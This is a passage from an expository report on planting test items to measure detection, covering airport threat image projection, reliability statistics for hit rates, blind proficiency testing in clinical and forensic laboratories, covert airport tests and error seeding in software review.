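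In the US, the law is stricter about other tests than about TIP. Under section 44935 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a screener who fails an "operational test" of a task may not perform that task again until they have completed remedial training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applies this rule to covert tests. The section also requires an annual evaluation of every screener, but it doesn't mention TIP, for which the TSA has its own policy. The TSA's director at each airport checks TIP scores monthly and sends screeners for remedial training if they find less than a target percentage of the fictional items. The TSA keeps the target secret. Judging TIP by a percentage makes sense because misses are routine. At one European airport, screeners missed about 12% of fictional items, so suspending them after every miss would soon leave the checkpoint without staff.

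*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the policy worked less well than intended. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent no TIP results to the national database. The TSA explained that it had installed new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with TIP and had left TIP switched off on them for an extended period. Some older machines could not upload their results automatically, and staff did not always upload them by hand. The TSA had no procedure for identifying airports that failed to report.

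The agency did use the results it received to maintain its library. It could replace images that nearly everyone found and check whether images that many people missed were unrealistically hard. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used local results to decide who needed training. But nobody at headquarters had looked for national trends, such as a kind of weapon that screeners across the country were missing.

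GAO recommended that the TSA collect complete results and analyse them nationally. The TSA began sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing data. In July 2017, after analysing several months of results, it reported that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but could not help much in designing training, because the software adds threats to bags at random. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. The TSA's reason is not entirely convincing, since a random sample of threats is a reasonable way to learn which kinds screeners miss. The agency preferred intelligence reports and covert tests, and there is a better case for these because they can reveal methods that the TIP library does not yet include.

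### Fictional items that look fictional

If screeners recognise the projection instead of the weapon, their scores will be too high, and they may get into the habit of looking for signs of projection. The ethnographer Bassetti reported in 2018 that screeners sometimes spotted TIP images because they looked artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* later examined how common such artifacts are.

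In initial interviews, nine screeners mainly described two kinds of visual artifact that gave the test away. In a placement artifact, the item seems to pass through another object, such as a bomb that cuts into the solid heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, the item lies at an odd angle to everything around it, such as a tilted bomb beside a laptop and belt that lie straight. None of the screeners had noticed a sound or delay that gave the test away.

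Another 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from a European airport. They found placement artifacts in 17% of the images and alignment artifacts in 15%, and 24% had at least one of the two. They also judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% of the images had an artifact, an unrealistic scenario or both.

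This explains why Buser later wrote that one-third of TIP images look unrealistic. Buser added that screeners could therefore recognise them by their artifacts, but that applies only to the 24% with artifacts. The other 10% show a well-made projection in an unlikely place, where the weapon is easy to see. The raters were also looking for specific faults. When first asked for a general impression, they called only 14% of the images artificial, which may be closer to what a busy screener notices.

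Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether artifacts help screeners find the items. They showed the same images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the ratings. Each screener inspected 600 images, 150 of them with a fictional item, and marked the location of anything suspicious. The researchers then modelled how artifacts and other image features affected the share of screeners who missed the item.

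Alignment artifacts made items easier to find, but placement artifacts had no detectable effect. A likely reason is that an odd angle catches the eye before the viewer knows what the object is. To notice that a bomb passes through a shoe, the viewer must first see the bomb and the shoe as separate objects, and by then has probably found the bomb.

The effect was small. By the model's estimate, screeners would miss an item with an alignment artifact 6.5 percentage points more often if the artifact were removed. Since about one image in six has such an artifact, the overall miss rate at the airport would rise by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Given the statistical uncertainty, the rise could be from about 0.6 to 1.6 points. How hard the item was to recognise mattered about three times as much as alignment, and how much other objects covered it mattered about twice as much as alignment.

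Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners are not mainly hunting for artifacts, since they find 88% of the items and only one in six is misaligned. This is a good argument that screeners don't rely on artifacts alone, but a screener could still get used to checking for odd angles first and overlook a real weapon that lies straight. The experiment could not detect this because it contained only projected threats. The estimate also comes from comparing different images, so it depends on the model having accounted for whatever else made the misaligned items easy to find. The images came from machines that show a single flat view, and artifacts may look different in the multiple views or rotatable 3D images that newer scanners produce.

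Easy bags distort the scores much more than artifacts do. Excluding images of bags with little in them lowered the hit rate by about 10 points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the usual TIP score overstates how well screeners search the bags that matter most. Clutter also hides artifacts. Only 6% of images of at least medium complexity had one, compared with 24% of all images.

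Software could therefore make TIP both harder and more realistic by estimating how cluttered each bag is and putting more of the fictional items into the fuller ones. It should avoid trays of loose belongings, because 65% of the images with an item projected into a tray had an artifact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise still using some simple bags, though. Otherwise, screeners might learn that simple bags never contain threats.

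### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

The field data on TIP mostly record how often screeners find fictional items. They do not show whether the same screeners would miss more real weapons without TIP. The TSA's view that TIP is an effective vigilance tool has this weakness, because the TSA analysed results only from machines with TIP switched on.

Two field studies used TIP scores to track screeners' attention over time. According to CASRA, Meuter and Lacherez found that when workload was high, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster and faster. Buser and colleagues had screeners work in a remote room for up to an hour at a time over four months. The screeners' hit rate also fell with time, but only when they were inspecting many images per minute. So the usual supply of fictional items does not fully protect attention when workload is high. The decline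 might have been steeper without these items, but neither study could check this, because without TIP there would have been no hit rate to measure.

Laboratory work makes it plausible that TIP helps. Godwin (2008), in *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, found that professional screeners are vulnerable to the low-prevalence effect and suggested adding more dummy items. Wolfe's bursts also helped newly trained officers, but they made threats far more common than TIP does, and the effect of a burst soon fades. An airport that plants an item in one bag in 50 might get a much smaller benefit, or no detectable benefit.

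Buser and colleagues later compared TIP scores with the results of covert tests and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of how well screeners find real threats. This supports using TIP to measure screeners' performance, but it does not show whether TIP improves it.

The TSA could have tested this when it left TIP switched off on its new machines, by having covert testers carry weapons through checkpoints with and without TIP and comparing the results. GAO describes no such comparison, and the TSA later decided that its covert-test results from earlier years were unreliable.

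An experiment looks feasible. An aviation authority could choose at random which airports use TIP in which months, and measure detection with covert tests that local staff do not run. Suppose screeners find 70% of the carried weapons without TIP and 80% with it. About 290 tests under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference if the results were independent, but results from the same airport tend to resemble each other, so the experiment would need more. The TSA was running roughly 6,500 covert tests a year when GAO examined its programme. Where the law requires airports to use TIP, the authority could compare TIP rates of 1% and 4%, although the difference in detection would probably be smaller and take more tests to detect.

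## Scoring a reviewer: how many planted errors are enough

Airports retrain screeners whose TIP scores are too low, so those scores should depend more on the screener's skill than on luck. A screener at a busy checkpoint sees hundreds of fictional items in half a year, but someone who reviews code or experiments may see only ten planted errors in that time, which is too few to judge how well they find errors.

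Suppose each of 20 reviewers would find 70% of planted errors in the long run. If each gets ten errors, about three will find five or fewer, and about three will find nine or ten. Their manager might retrain the low scorers and hold up the high scorers as examples, although the only difference between them is luck.

### The margin of error in a hit rate

A reviewer who finds 7 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a long-run hit rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval). For a reviewer who finds 70 of 100, the interval is roughly 60% to 78%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of planted errors, so halving the width takes about four times as many errors.

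These figures come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly for small samples. If a reviewer finds 10 out of 10 errors, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%.

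Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that the textbook interval also fails in less extreme cases. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, it contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend Wilson's interval, or a very similar one, for samples of up to 40. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova reached the same conclusion about small tests of AI models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). Arawjo's software for such tests, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

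Even Wilson's interval is too narrow if the planted errors are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about one passage, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. Similarly, a reviewer who is tired when reading one document, or who doesn't know its subject, could miss several of its errors. Suppose an organiser plants 20 errors, five in each of four documents, and results within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The 20 errors then give only about as much information as 11 independent ones. Putting one error in each of 20 documents avoids the problem.

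### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

An organisation that wants to compare reviewers also needs to know how much they really differ. A margin of error of 10 points matters little if hit rates range from 30% to 95%, but it makes a ranking useless if everyone is between 75% and 80%. Reliability takes both into account. It is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

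reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of chance errors)

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the test. They divide each person's planted errors into two halves, calculate a hit rate for each half, and check whether people who score well on one half also score well on the other. The correlation between the halves is the reliability of a test half as long as the real one. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to any other length:

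r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 planted errors, and scores on one half of the errors have a correlation of 0.20 with scores on the other half. Then r₁ is 0.20 for a test of ten errors. For all 20 errors, k is 2 and the reliability is 0.40 / 1.20, or 0.33, so two-thirds of the variance in the scores is due to chance. A reliability of 0.7 would take about 9.3 times as many errors as the ten-error test, or 93. A reliability of 0.9 would take 36 times as many, or 360.

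Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, cite 0.7 as the usual minimum reliability for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, the textbooks the paper cites recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

### Four years of scores at one airport

Buser and colleagues tested whether the formula works for TIP, where conditions are less controlled than in a written exam because every fictional item appears in a different bag and screeners may improve or decline while the software collects their results. They analysed 1,199,838 TIP events (bags with a fictional item) from 728 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added an item to 2.9% of bags.

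They paired each screener's consecutive events, randomly split each pair between two halves, and correlated the two halves' hit rates across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Reliability rose with the number of events almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the number of events needed for a given reliability grew over the four years.

| Half-year | Events for reliability of 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 | Screeners with too few events for 0.9 |
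|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 52% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 50% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 100% |

At a rate of 2.9%, a screener has to inspect about 3,200 bags to see 93 fictional items and about 25,000 to see 728. The average screener saw 345 fictional items per half-year, enough for a reliability of about 0.9 at the start and 0.8 at the end. A code reviewer who got one planted error a week would get 26 in half a year. If code reviewers differed as much as these screeners did in the first half-year, the reliability of their scores would be only about 0.4.

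The airport needed more events because of a ceiling effect. The average hit rate rose over the four years and was below 90% only in the first five half-years. When nearly everyone finds nearly everything, the best screeners can't score much higher than the rest. Chance variation in scores also shrinks near 100%, but at this airport the real differences between screeners shrank faster.

Scores can become less reliable when reviewers' hit rates rise and move closer together, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers find 80% of 100 planted errors on average, and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, so the reliability is 6² / (6² + 4²), or 0.69. If the average rises to 95% and the true standard deviation falls to 2 points, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, but the reliability drops to 0.46.

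Buser and colleagues could not tell why the hit rate rose. The screeners may have become more skilled through experience and training, the airport may have hired better ones, or the screeners may have learned to recognise the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so most could have stayed the same from one year to the next. Its two libraries each held about 1,000 images, with every threat shown from four angles. If the libraries had no threats in common and no images were replaced, a screener with the average number of events would have seen each threat five or six times in four years. Familiarity is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the rise.

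An airport could separate the two explanations by comparing hit rates on old and newly added images in the same month. If screeners have improved, they should also find more of the new items than screeners found when the earlier images were new. This works only if the new images are as hard as the earlier ones.

Hofer and Schwaninger found a similar limit in 2005. They correlated cabin-baggage screeners' hit rates on odd and even days, and got 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Comparing successive periods instead gave at most 0.58. Correcting for the split in the data, which they did not do, would raise the 0.33 to about 0.50 and the 0.58 to about 0.73. Scores for 74 hold-baggage screeners were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

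Hofer and Schwaninger offered two explanations for the difference. The first was that nearly all the cabin screeners had reached very high hit rates, while the hold-baggage images were harder. The second was that the hold-baggage system used prepared images, so each threat always appeared in the same bag, whereas a cabin screener might get a weapon in an empty bag or a crowded one by chance. Buser and colleagues' airport also projected items into passengers' own bags, but hit rates there stayed below 90%, and about 100 events were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Scores can therefore be reliable even when the bags vary at random, so the very high hit rates are the more likely explanation for the 2005 difference.

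### Do high scorers find more real items?

Scores can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Screeners who press the threat button at the slightest doubt will have high hit rates month after month, and so will screeners who are good at spotting badly projected images. To check whether TIP scores are valid, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport.

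Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it were 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation higher a screener's TIP score was, according to the paper's table, or 1.48 times according to its text. If an average screener passes a test 79% of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average would pass about 85% of the time, and one a standard deviation below average about 72%. TIP scores predicted test results, but only modestly. The difficulty of the test mattered far more. The odds of finding the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. However, the quality-control team reassessed the difficulty after learning the outcome, which may have exaggerated this contrast.

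Each TIP score covered the half-year before and after the covert test, so some of the events came after the result they were supposed to predict. Screeners also discussed the outcome with the team, and those who failed may have tried harder afterwards. That would make the scores look less informative than they are.

The comparison is good evidence that TIP scores can rank screeners, at least when each has many events (here, an average of 1,072). Buser and colleagues also recommend using the scores to track performance over time. The covert tests support this use less directly, because a screener's score could still rise because the images have become familiar.

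However, a TIP score does not measure the share of real threats that screeners catch. Hit rates were higher for TIP than for covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to detect 90% of actual threats. The 79% from the covert tests does not measure that share either, because it depends on how cleverly the airport's testers hid the items.

Earlier evidence was weaker. In 2017, Mitroff and two colleagues compared TIP scores with covert tests while evaluating a mobile game as a way to assess screeners. According to Buser and colleagues, that study found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. Such results are hard to interpret because there are few covert tests, which makes their scores unreliable. If one covert test is as informative about a screener as one TIP event was in the first half-year, ten tests per person give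 a reliability of only 0.20. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 will have a correlation of about 0.40 at most, even if they measure exactly the same ability, so a true relationship could easily go undetected in a small data set.

Breast screening allows a comparison with targets that nobody planted, because some of the women screened have cancer. Only about 7 in 1,000 do, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) in *Screening Mammography*, so judging a reader by their ordinary work can take years. Screening programmes therefore also give readers test sets, which are collections of mammograms with known outcomes.

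Soh and colleagues had ten experts reread mammograms they had reported in the clinic up to five years before. When the experts could see the women's earlier images, as in the clinic, agreement between the two readings was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five other experts who read one test set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so testing seems to have had little effect on how the experts read. The experts tended to do better in the test than in the clinic. But Soh and colleagues had aimed to give each expert equal numbers of cancers that the expert had missed and found in the clinic. If some of those misses were bad luck, the experts would catch more on a second reading in any setting.

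*Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test Set–based Assessment Scheme* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared readers' test scores with their clinical results. Readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in clinical practice, compared with 7.9 for other readers, and a smaller share of the women they recalled had cancer. If they had simply been more reluctant to recall women, that share should have been higher, so the test seems to have identified readers who were less able to recognise cancer. This is better evidence than covert tests can provide, because nobody planted the cancers found in practice. However, it applies only to the lowest scorers and does not show that the test can rank other readers.

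### Rules for individuals, teams and trends

If an organisation sets a minimum hit rate, it should act only when a reviewer's whole confidence interval lies below it. With a minimum of 80%, that means the reviewer found 12 or fewer of 20 planted errors, or 72 or fewer of 100. Reviewers with slightly higher scores may also be below the standard, but the organisation needs more results to know. A sensible next step is a longer test that gives everyone the same planted errors, along with some sound items to measure false alarms. Rankings that have consequences should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 events at the airport Buser and colleagues studied.

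Organisers should also expect low scores to rise without training. With 20 planted errors and a reliability of 0.33, a reviewer who scores 10 points below average will on average be only about 3 points below next time. If the organisation retrains such reviewers, their scores will rise by nearly 7 points on average even if the training is useless. To measure the effect of training, it has to compare retrained reviewers with similar ones who have not yet been retrained.

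Pooling a team's results makes small numbers of errors per reviewer more useful. If 12 reviewers each get 10 different errors and together find 84 of the 120, the team's interval is about 61% to 77%. But if all 12 get the same 10 errors, the organisation has still sampled only 10 errors, and one very hard error can lower the whole team's score. Giving everyone the same errors is better for comparing reviewers, but the team's overall miss rate is better estimated with different ones.

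A team's hit rate can rise over time because the planted errors have become easier or more familiar, and it can fall because someone has replaced the easy ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This restores the differences between screeners' scores, but the new scores can't be compared with those from earlier months. An organisation that wants to compare both reviewers and periods can prepare a large stock of sufficiently hard errors in advance, randomly assign them to quarters, and use each one only once. The quarters will then be about equally hard on average, and no reviewer will have seen the errors before. The organisation should also track false alarms, because the hit rate can rise simply because reviewers have become more willing to report errors.

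## Hiding the test: blind samples and covert tests

Even a reliable score is misleading if people work differently during a test than they normally do. Organisers can reduce this problem by concealing the test to one of three degrees.

In an *announced test*, staff know which item is the test but not the answer. Their score shows what they can do when they try their best.

In a *hidden test*, such as TIP, staff know that some of their items are tests, and perhaps how many, but not which ones. The score measures ordinary performance provided the programme is permanent, because the possibility of a test is then part of the normal job.

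In an *undeclared test*, reviewers don't know they are being tested. The score shows how they work when they think nobody is checking, but organisers can't keep the tests secret for long. Once organisers tell a reviewer about a missed error, reviewers know that tests exist. Undeclared tests can therefore measure reviewers' performance, but they can't provide the regular feedback that helps maintain their skill.

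### Clinical laboratories know which samples are tests

In the US, clinical laboratories that do more than the simplest tests must join an approved proficiency testing programme, which sends them samples with undisclosed contents. The rules are in Title 42, Part 493, Subpart H of the Code of Federal Regulations.

In bacteriology, for example, a score below 80% is unsatisfactory, and a laboratory that returns its results late scores zero. Two unsatisfactory scores within three rounds count as "unsuccessful" performance. The first time this happens, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) may order training or technical help instead of imposing sanctions, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has not shown that it is fixing the problem, or it has a poor record. A suspension of the laboratory's certificate for a specialty lasts at least six months, and the laboratory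 must do well in two consecutive rounds before CMS will consider lifting it.

These tests are announced. The analyst and the laboratory director must sign a statement that they handled the samples like patients' specimens, so the analyst almost certainly knows which samples are the test. The rules try to secure ordinary performance by regulating behaviour rather than by hiding the test. The usual staff must test the samples by the usual methods, and no more often than they would test a patient's. They may not discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. If a laboratory intentionally sends a sample elsewhere for analysis, CMS may revoke its certification for at least a year.

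Laboratories had done some of these things before the rules took effect in the 1990s. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) described surveys by the Centers for Disease Control that included both announced and undeclared samples. Most laboratories had perfect scores on the announced samples. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, reports that the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the undeclared samples, which arrived with fake paperwork as part of the normal workload. The laboratories had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

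The rules now forbid all three practices, so the gap may have narrowed, but an inspector can't easily tell whether someone ran a sample twice. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) warns that some laboratories still report the average of several measurements when they would measure a real sample only once. Suppose a laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 6% around the true value, and a result passes if it is within 10%. A single measurement passes about 90% of the time, but the average of four passes 99.9% of the time. The laboratory would pass almost every test, even though about one in ten patients would get a result outside the limit.

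Subpart H requires only announced tests in clinical laboratories, although the law review article says that federal law requires blind testing there. Pistillo and colleagues cite these rules and TIP as precedents for planting flaws in AI agents' work, but the two measure different things, and only TIP hides which item is the test.

### Mock cases in a forensic laboratory

Forensic laboratories also take announced tests to keep their accreditation. In a 1977 national study, they made more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples than on announced ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) recounts this result and describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began adding hidden tests to its announced ones in 2015. The centre aims for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's completed casework.

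A separate quality division builds the cases. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label and packs the tubes in a standard police kit. It invents a driver, picks a street address from an online map and reserves a real police case number. The kit then passes through the police property room to get the usual barcode. The division puts a real officer's name on the request for analysis, with the officer's consent, and briefs the officer because an analyst may call with questions.

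Fingerprint cases need more preparation. The sheriff's office lets the centre enter five volunteers' prints in the regional database under false names. The mock crimes are always burglaries, car thefts or similar offences, because examiners search for prints from those crimes only in the local database. A search of the state or national databases could expose the test, because they hold the staff's prints under their real names.

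By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 hidden cases and recognised 51 of them, about 6%, as tests. Hundl and colleagues' total of 901 includes 40 firearms verifications in which the examiners knew they were taking part. The centre judged every case satisfactory. The last column of the table shows how high the true error rate could still be, at 95% confidence, after n cases without an error, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

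| Section | Hidden cases completed | Recognised as tests | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11.3% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17.1% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 52.7% |

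Many of the details that gave test cases away were in the paperwork and packaging rather than the evidence. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so quality division staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. Several blood kits with nearly consecutive case numbers ended up in the same rack. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that they had almost identical drug samples. Sometimes the evidence itself looked wrong, as when a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

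The centre knows these details because its director made a bet with the staff. Anyone who correctly reports a mock case gets a $10 gift card, and anyone who is wrong pays him a dollar. At those odds, guessing is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above one in eleven. Yet in about four years he collected only a couple of dollars, so analysts seem to have reported a case only when they were nearly certain. They probably suspected more than 51 cases, and may have taken extra care over some of them.

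Examiners recognised mock cases more often in a trial by the Dutch national police, which the law review article also describes. Firearms examiners completed 779 real cases and 21 mock ones in 2015 and 2016, and spotted three of the mock ones. All three combined cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which real requests seldom did. An outside test supplier would struggle to learn what a laboratory's real requests usually contain.

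Houston could rate a case satisfactory even if it contained a mistake, so its perfect record is less informative than it looks. In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and by going ahead they made that work impossible. The centre added another check but still counted the case as satisfactory. Firearms examiners may also avoid errors by calling comparisons inconclusive. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, they had made 570 determinations in 51 mock cases by June 2021 without an unsatisfactory result, but they answered "inconclusive" on about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. In the separate verification scheme, a second examiner worked without seeing the first one's conclusions, and the two initially disagreed in 8 of 40 cases.

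The tests may also have been too easy, although Houston's quality division builds some very hard cases. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) argues that a proficiency test needs items of varied difficulty to separate good performers from poor ones.

The centre also learned about its procedures from the programme. When an analyst captured only part of a phone's text messages, the centre rewrote its instructions. When a refrigerator failed, the 529 blood samples inside included 16 mock cases with known alcohol levels. The results for the mock cases were unchanged, which was good evidence that the real samples were unharmed. The tests also exposed a mistake by the quality division, which had contaminated a cocaine sample that should have been pure. An analyst reported methamphetamine in the sample, and further analysis confirmed the finding.

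The main obstacles to copying the programme are staffing and outside cooperation, not money for supplies. In 2018 Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies, nearly all for blood tubes, compared with about $28,000 on announced tests from outside suppliers. Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff, which is hard for a small laboratory without a quality division. It also needs access to the police's case system and police officers who will let it use their names. Case managers have to handle communication between analysts and investigators, or an analyst could expose a mock case with one phone call. Even Houston has not gained permission to put mock profiles in the national DNA database, so it can't test that step.

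### Covert tests at US airports

Airport screeners know that covert tests happen but not when. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

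If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 88% to 99%, so bad luck cannot explain the result. But the rate applies only to tests like these, and the government has kept most of their details secret. Outsiders cannot tell how skilfully the testers hid the items, how they chose the airports, or how many failures came from the scanner, the person reading the image or the hand search. So they cannot fairly compare this 4% detection rate with the 79% from covert tests at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied.

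The sample is also too small to compare US airports with one another. If the testers had visited ten airports seven times each, an airport that missed all seven items could still have a true detection rate of up to about 35%. Results like these can show that a determined attacker has a good chance of getting through, and can point to a weak step such as the pat-down. Testers can't use them to estimate the share of ordinary prohibited items that screeners miss or to tell whether detection is improving, unless they repeat the same scenarios.

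A 2019 GAO audit examined the covert tests run by two TSA offices. One office relied on airport staff and chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement, without systematically using information about which threats were most likely. GAO also found several factors that could be distorting this office's results. The other office used specialist testers and produced sounder results, but TSA was slow to act on them. This office had submitted nine weaknesses for correction since 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide who was responsible for correcting a weakness.

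Pistillo and colleagues cite this audit when they warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A test can also understate everyday detection if the testers hide things better than most offenders do, so the direction of the error depends on both the reviewers' behaviour and the testers' skill at hiding things.

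### How much does being watched matter?

The law review article argues that staff should work better overall if any case might be a test. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) tested a related question, the effect of being filmed, by having 100 students look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each student did the task twice, once alone and once with a camera in front and another behind. Before the filmed session, the experimenter told them that a stranger would analyse the recording.

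When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, students missed 30.7% of the tools on camera and 33.4% off camera. At 10% prevalence, the figures were 16.5% and 19.0%, and at 50% they were 6.0% and 6.3%.

Miyazaki attributes the improvement to a looser criterion, since sensitivity did not change reliably. The data do not separate this explanation well from an increase in sensitivity. Sensitivity was slightly higher on camera at every prevalence, and false alarms did not reliably increase, although they should have if students had only become more willing to report a tool. The overall effect is also uncertain, because a gap in misses at least this large would appear about one time in twenty even if filming made no difference. The students may also have got used to the cameras, or not believed that anyone would watch the recording.

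Still, a gain of less than three points is much smaller than the 27 points or more by which clinical laboratories did better on announced samples. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that the laboratories knew exactly which samples would affect their score and could treat those differently, while the cameras recorded every picture, so students could not save their effort for the ones that counted. If this is right, organisers gain most of the realism by concealing *which* items are tests, and much less by concealing that tests exist.

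That would make the choice between realism and consent easier, because people can agree to a programme without knowing when each test will come. Houston told its analysts about the mock cases in advance and promised to treat any errors like other quality problems. The federal body that develops forensic standards also recommends telling analysts that tests will be mixed in with their casework. Nobody has measured how much realism Houston gave up by telling its analysts, which would require comparing hidden and undeclared tests on similar staff.

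Undeclared tests are still useful for measuring how people work before any testing programme exists, which hidden tests cannot fully do. An organisation could run one round of undeclared tests as a baseline and then announce a permanent programme. But it would have to run that round without asking the reviewers, and they would find out just as it was asking them to trust the new programme.

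## Planting defects in code and manuscripts: measuring inspection and estimating what remains

A forensic laboratory plants mock cases to learn how well its analysts work. A software team about to release a program also needs to know how many errors remain beyond those its reviewers have found.

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested estimating the number of errors in software with a method from wildlife biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can release some marked fish, catch a sample later and count the marked fish in it. Mills's version uses planted errors as the marked fish. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits him with the idea and works out how accurate the estimates can be.

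### Mills's estimate

If reviewers find planted and natural errors equally easily, they should find about the same share of each:

natural errors found ÷ all natural errors ≈ planted errors found ÷ all planted errors

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

all natural errors ≈ natural errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural errors. The estimate is 30 × 20 ÷ 15, or 40 natural errors in total, so 10 remain.

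This figure is uncertain because chance affects how many of the planted errors reviewers find. Wilson's 95% interval for 15 out of 20 is about 53% to 89%, so anywhere from 4 to 26 natural errors could remain, even ignoring the role of chance in finding the natural errors. If the team planted 100 errors and reviewers found 75, the range would narrow to between 6 and 16. But then more than two-thirds of the errors in the program would be planted, and someone would have to remove them all.

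A difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors can distort the estimate more, and planting more errors doesn't reduce that distortion. In every row of the table, reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones, and only the ease of finding the natural errors changes.

| Ease of finding natural errors, compared with planted ones | Share of natural errors found | Natural errors in total | Natural errors remaining |
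|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as easy | 90% | 33 | 3 |
| Equally easy | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 times as easy | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Half as easy | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |

If natural errors are half as easy to find as planted ones, the true total is double the estimate, but the number remaining is five times its estimate. The method is least accurate for the number remaining, which the team cares about most.

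The Polytechnic Institute's report considers sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors were easy, and reviewers found all of them along with 10 easy natural errors. They found only 5 of the 10 hard planted errors, along with 20 hard natural ones. The estimated totals are then 10 easy and 40 hard natural errors, so 20 remain, instead of the 10 that a single estimate for all errors would give. Sorting helps only if someone can judge how hard each error is to find, including the natural errors already found, which may look obvious in hindsight.

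Organisers who don't know how their planted errors compare with natural ones can still learn from a bad result. If they deliberately plant easy errors and reviewers miss half of them, the reviewers have probably missed at least half of the natural ones too. Organisers can learn little from a good result on easy errors, because reviewers who find those may still miss hard ones.

### Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones?

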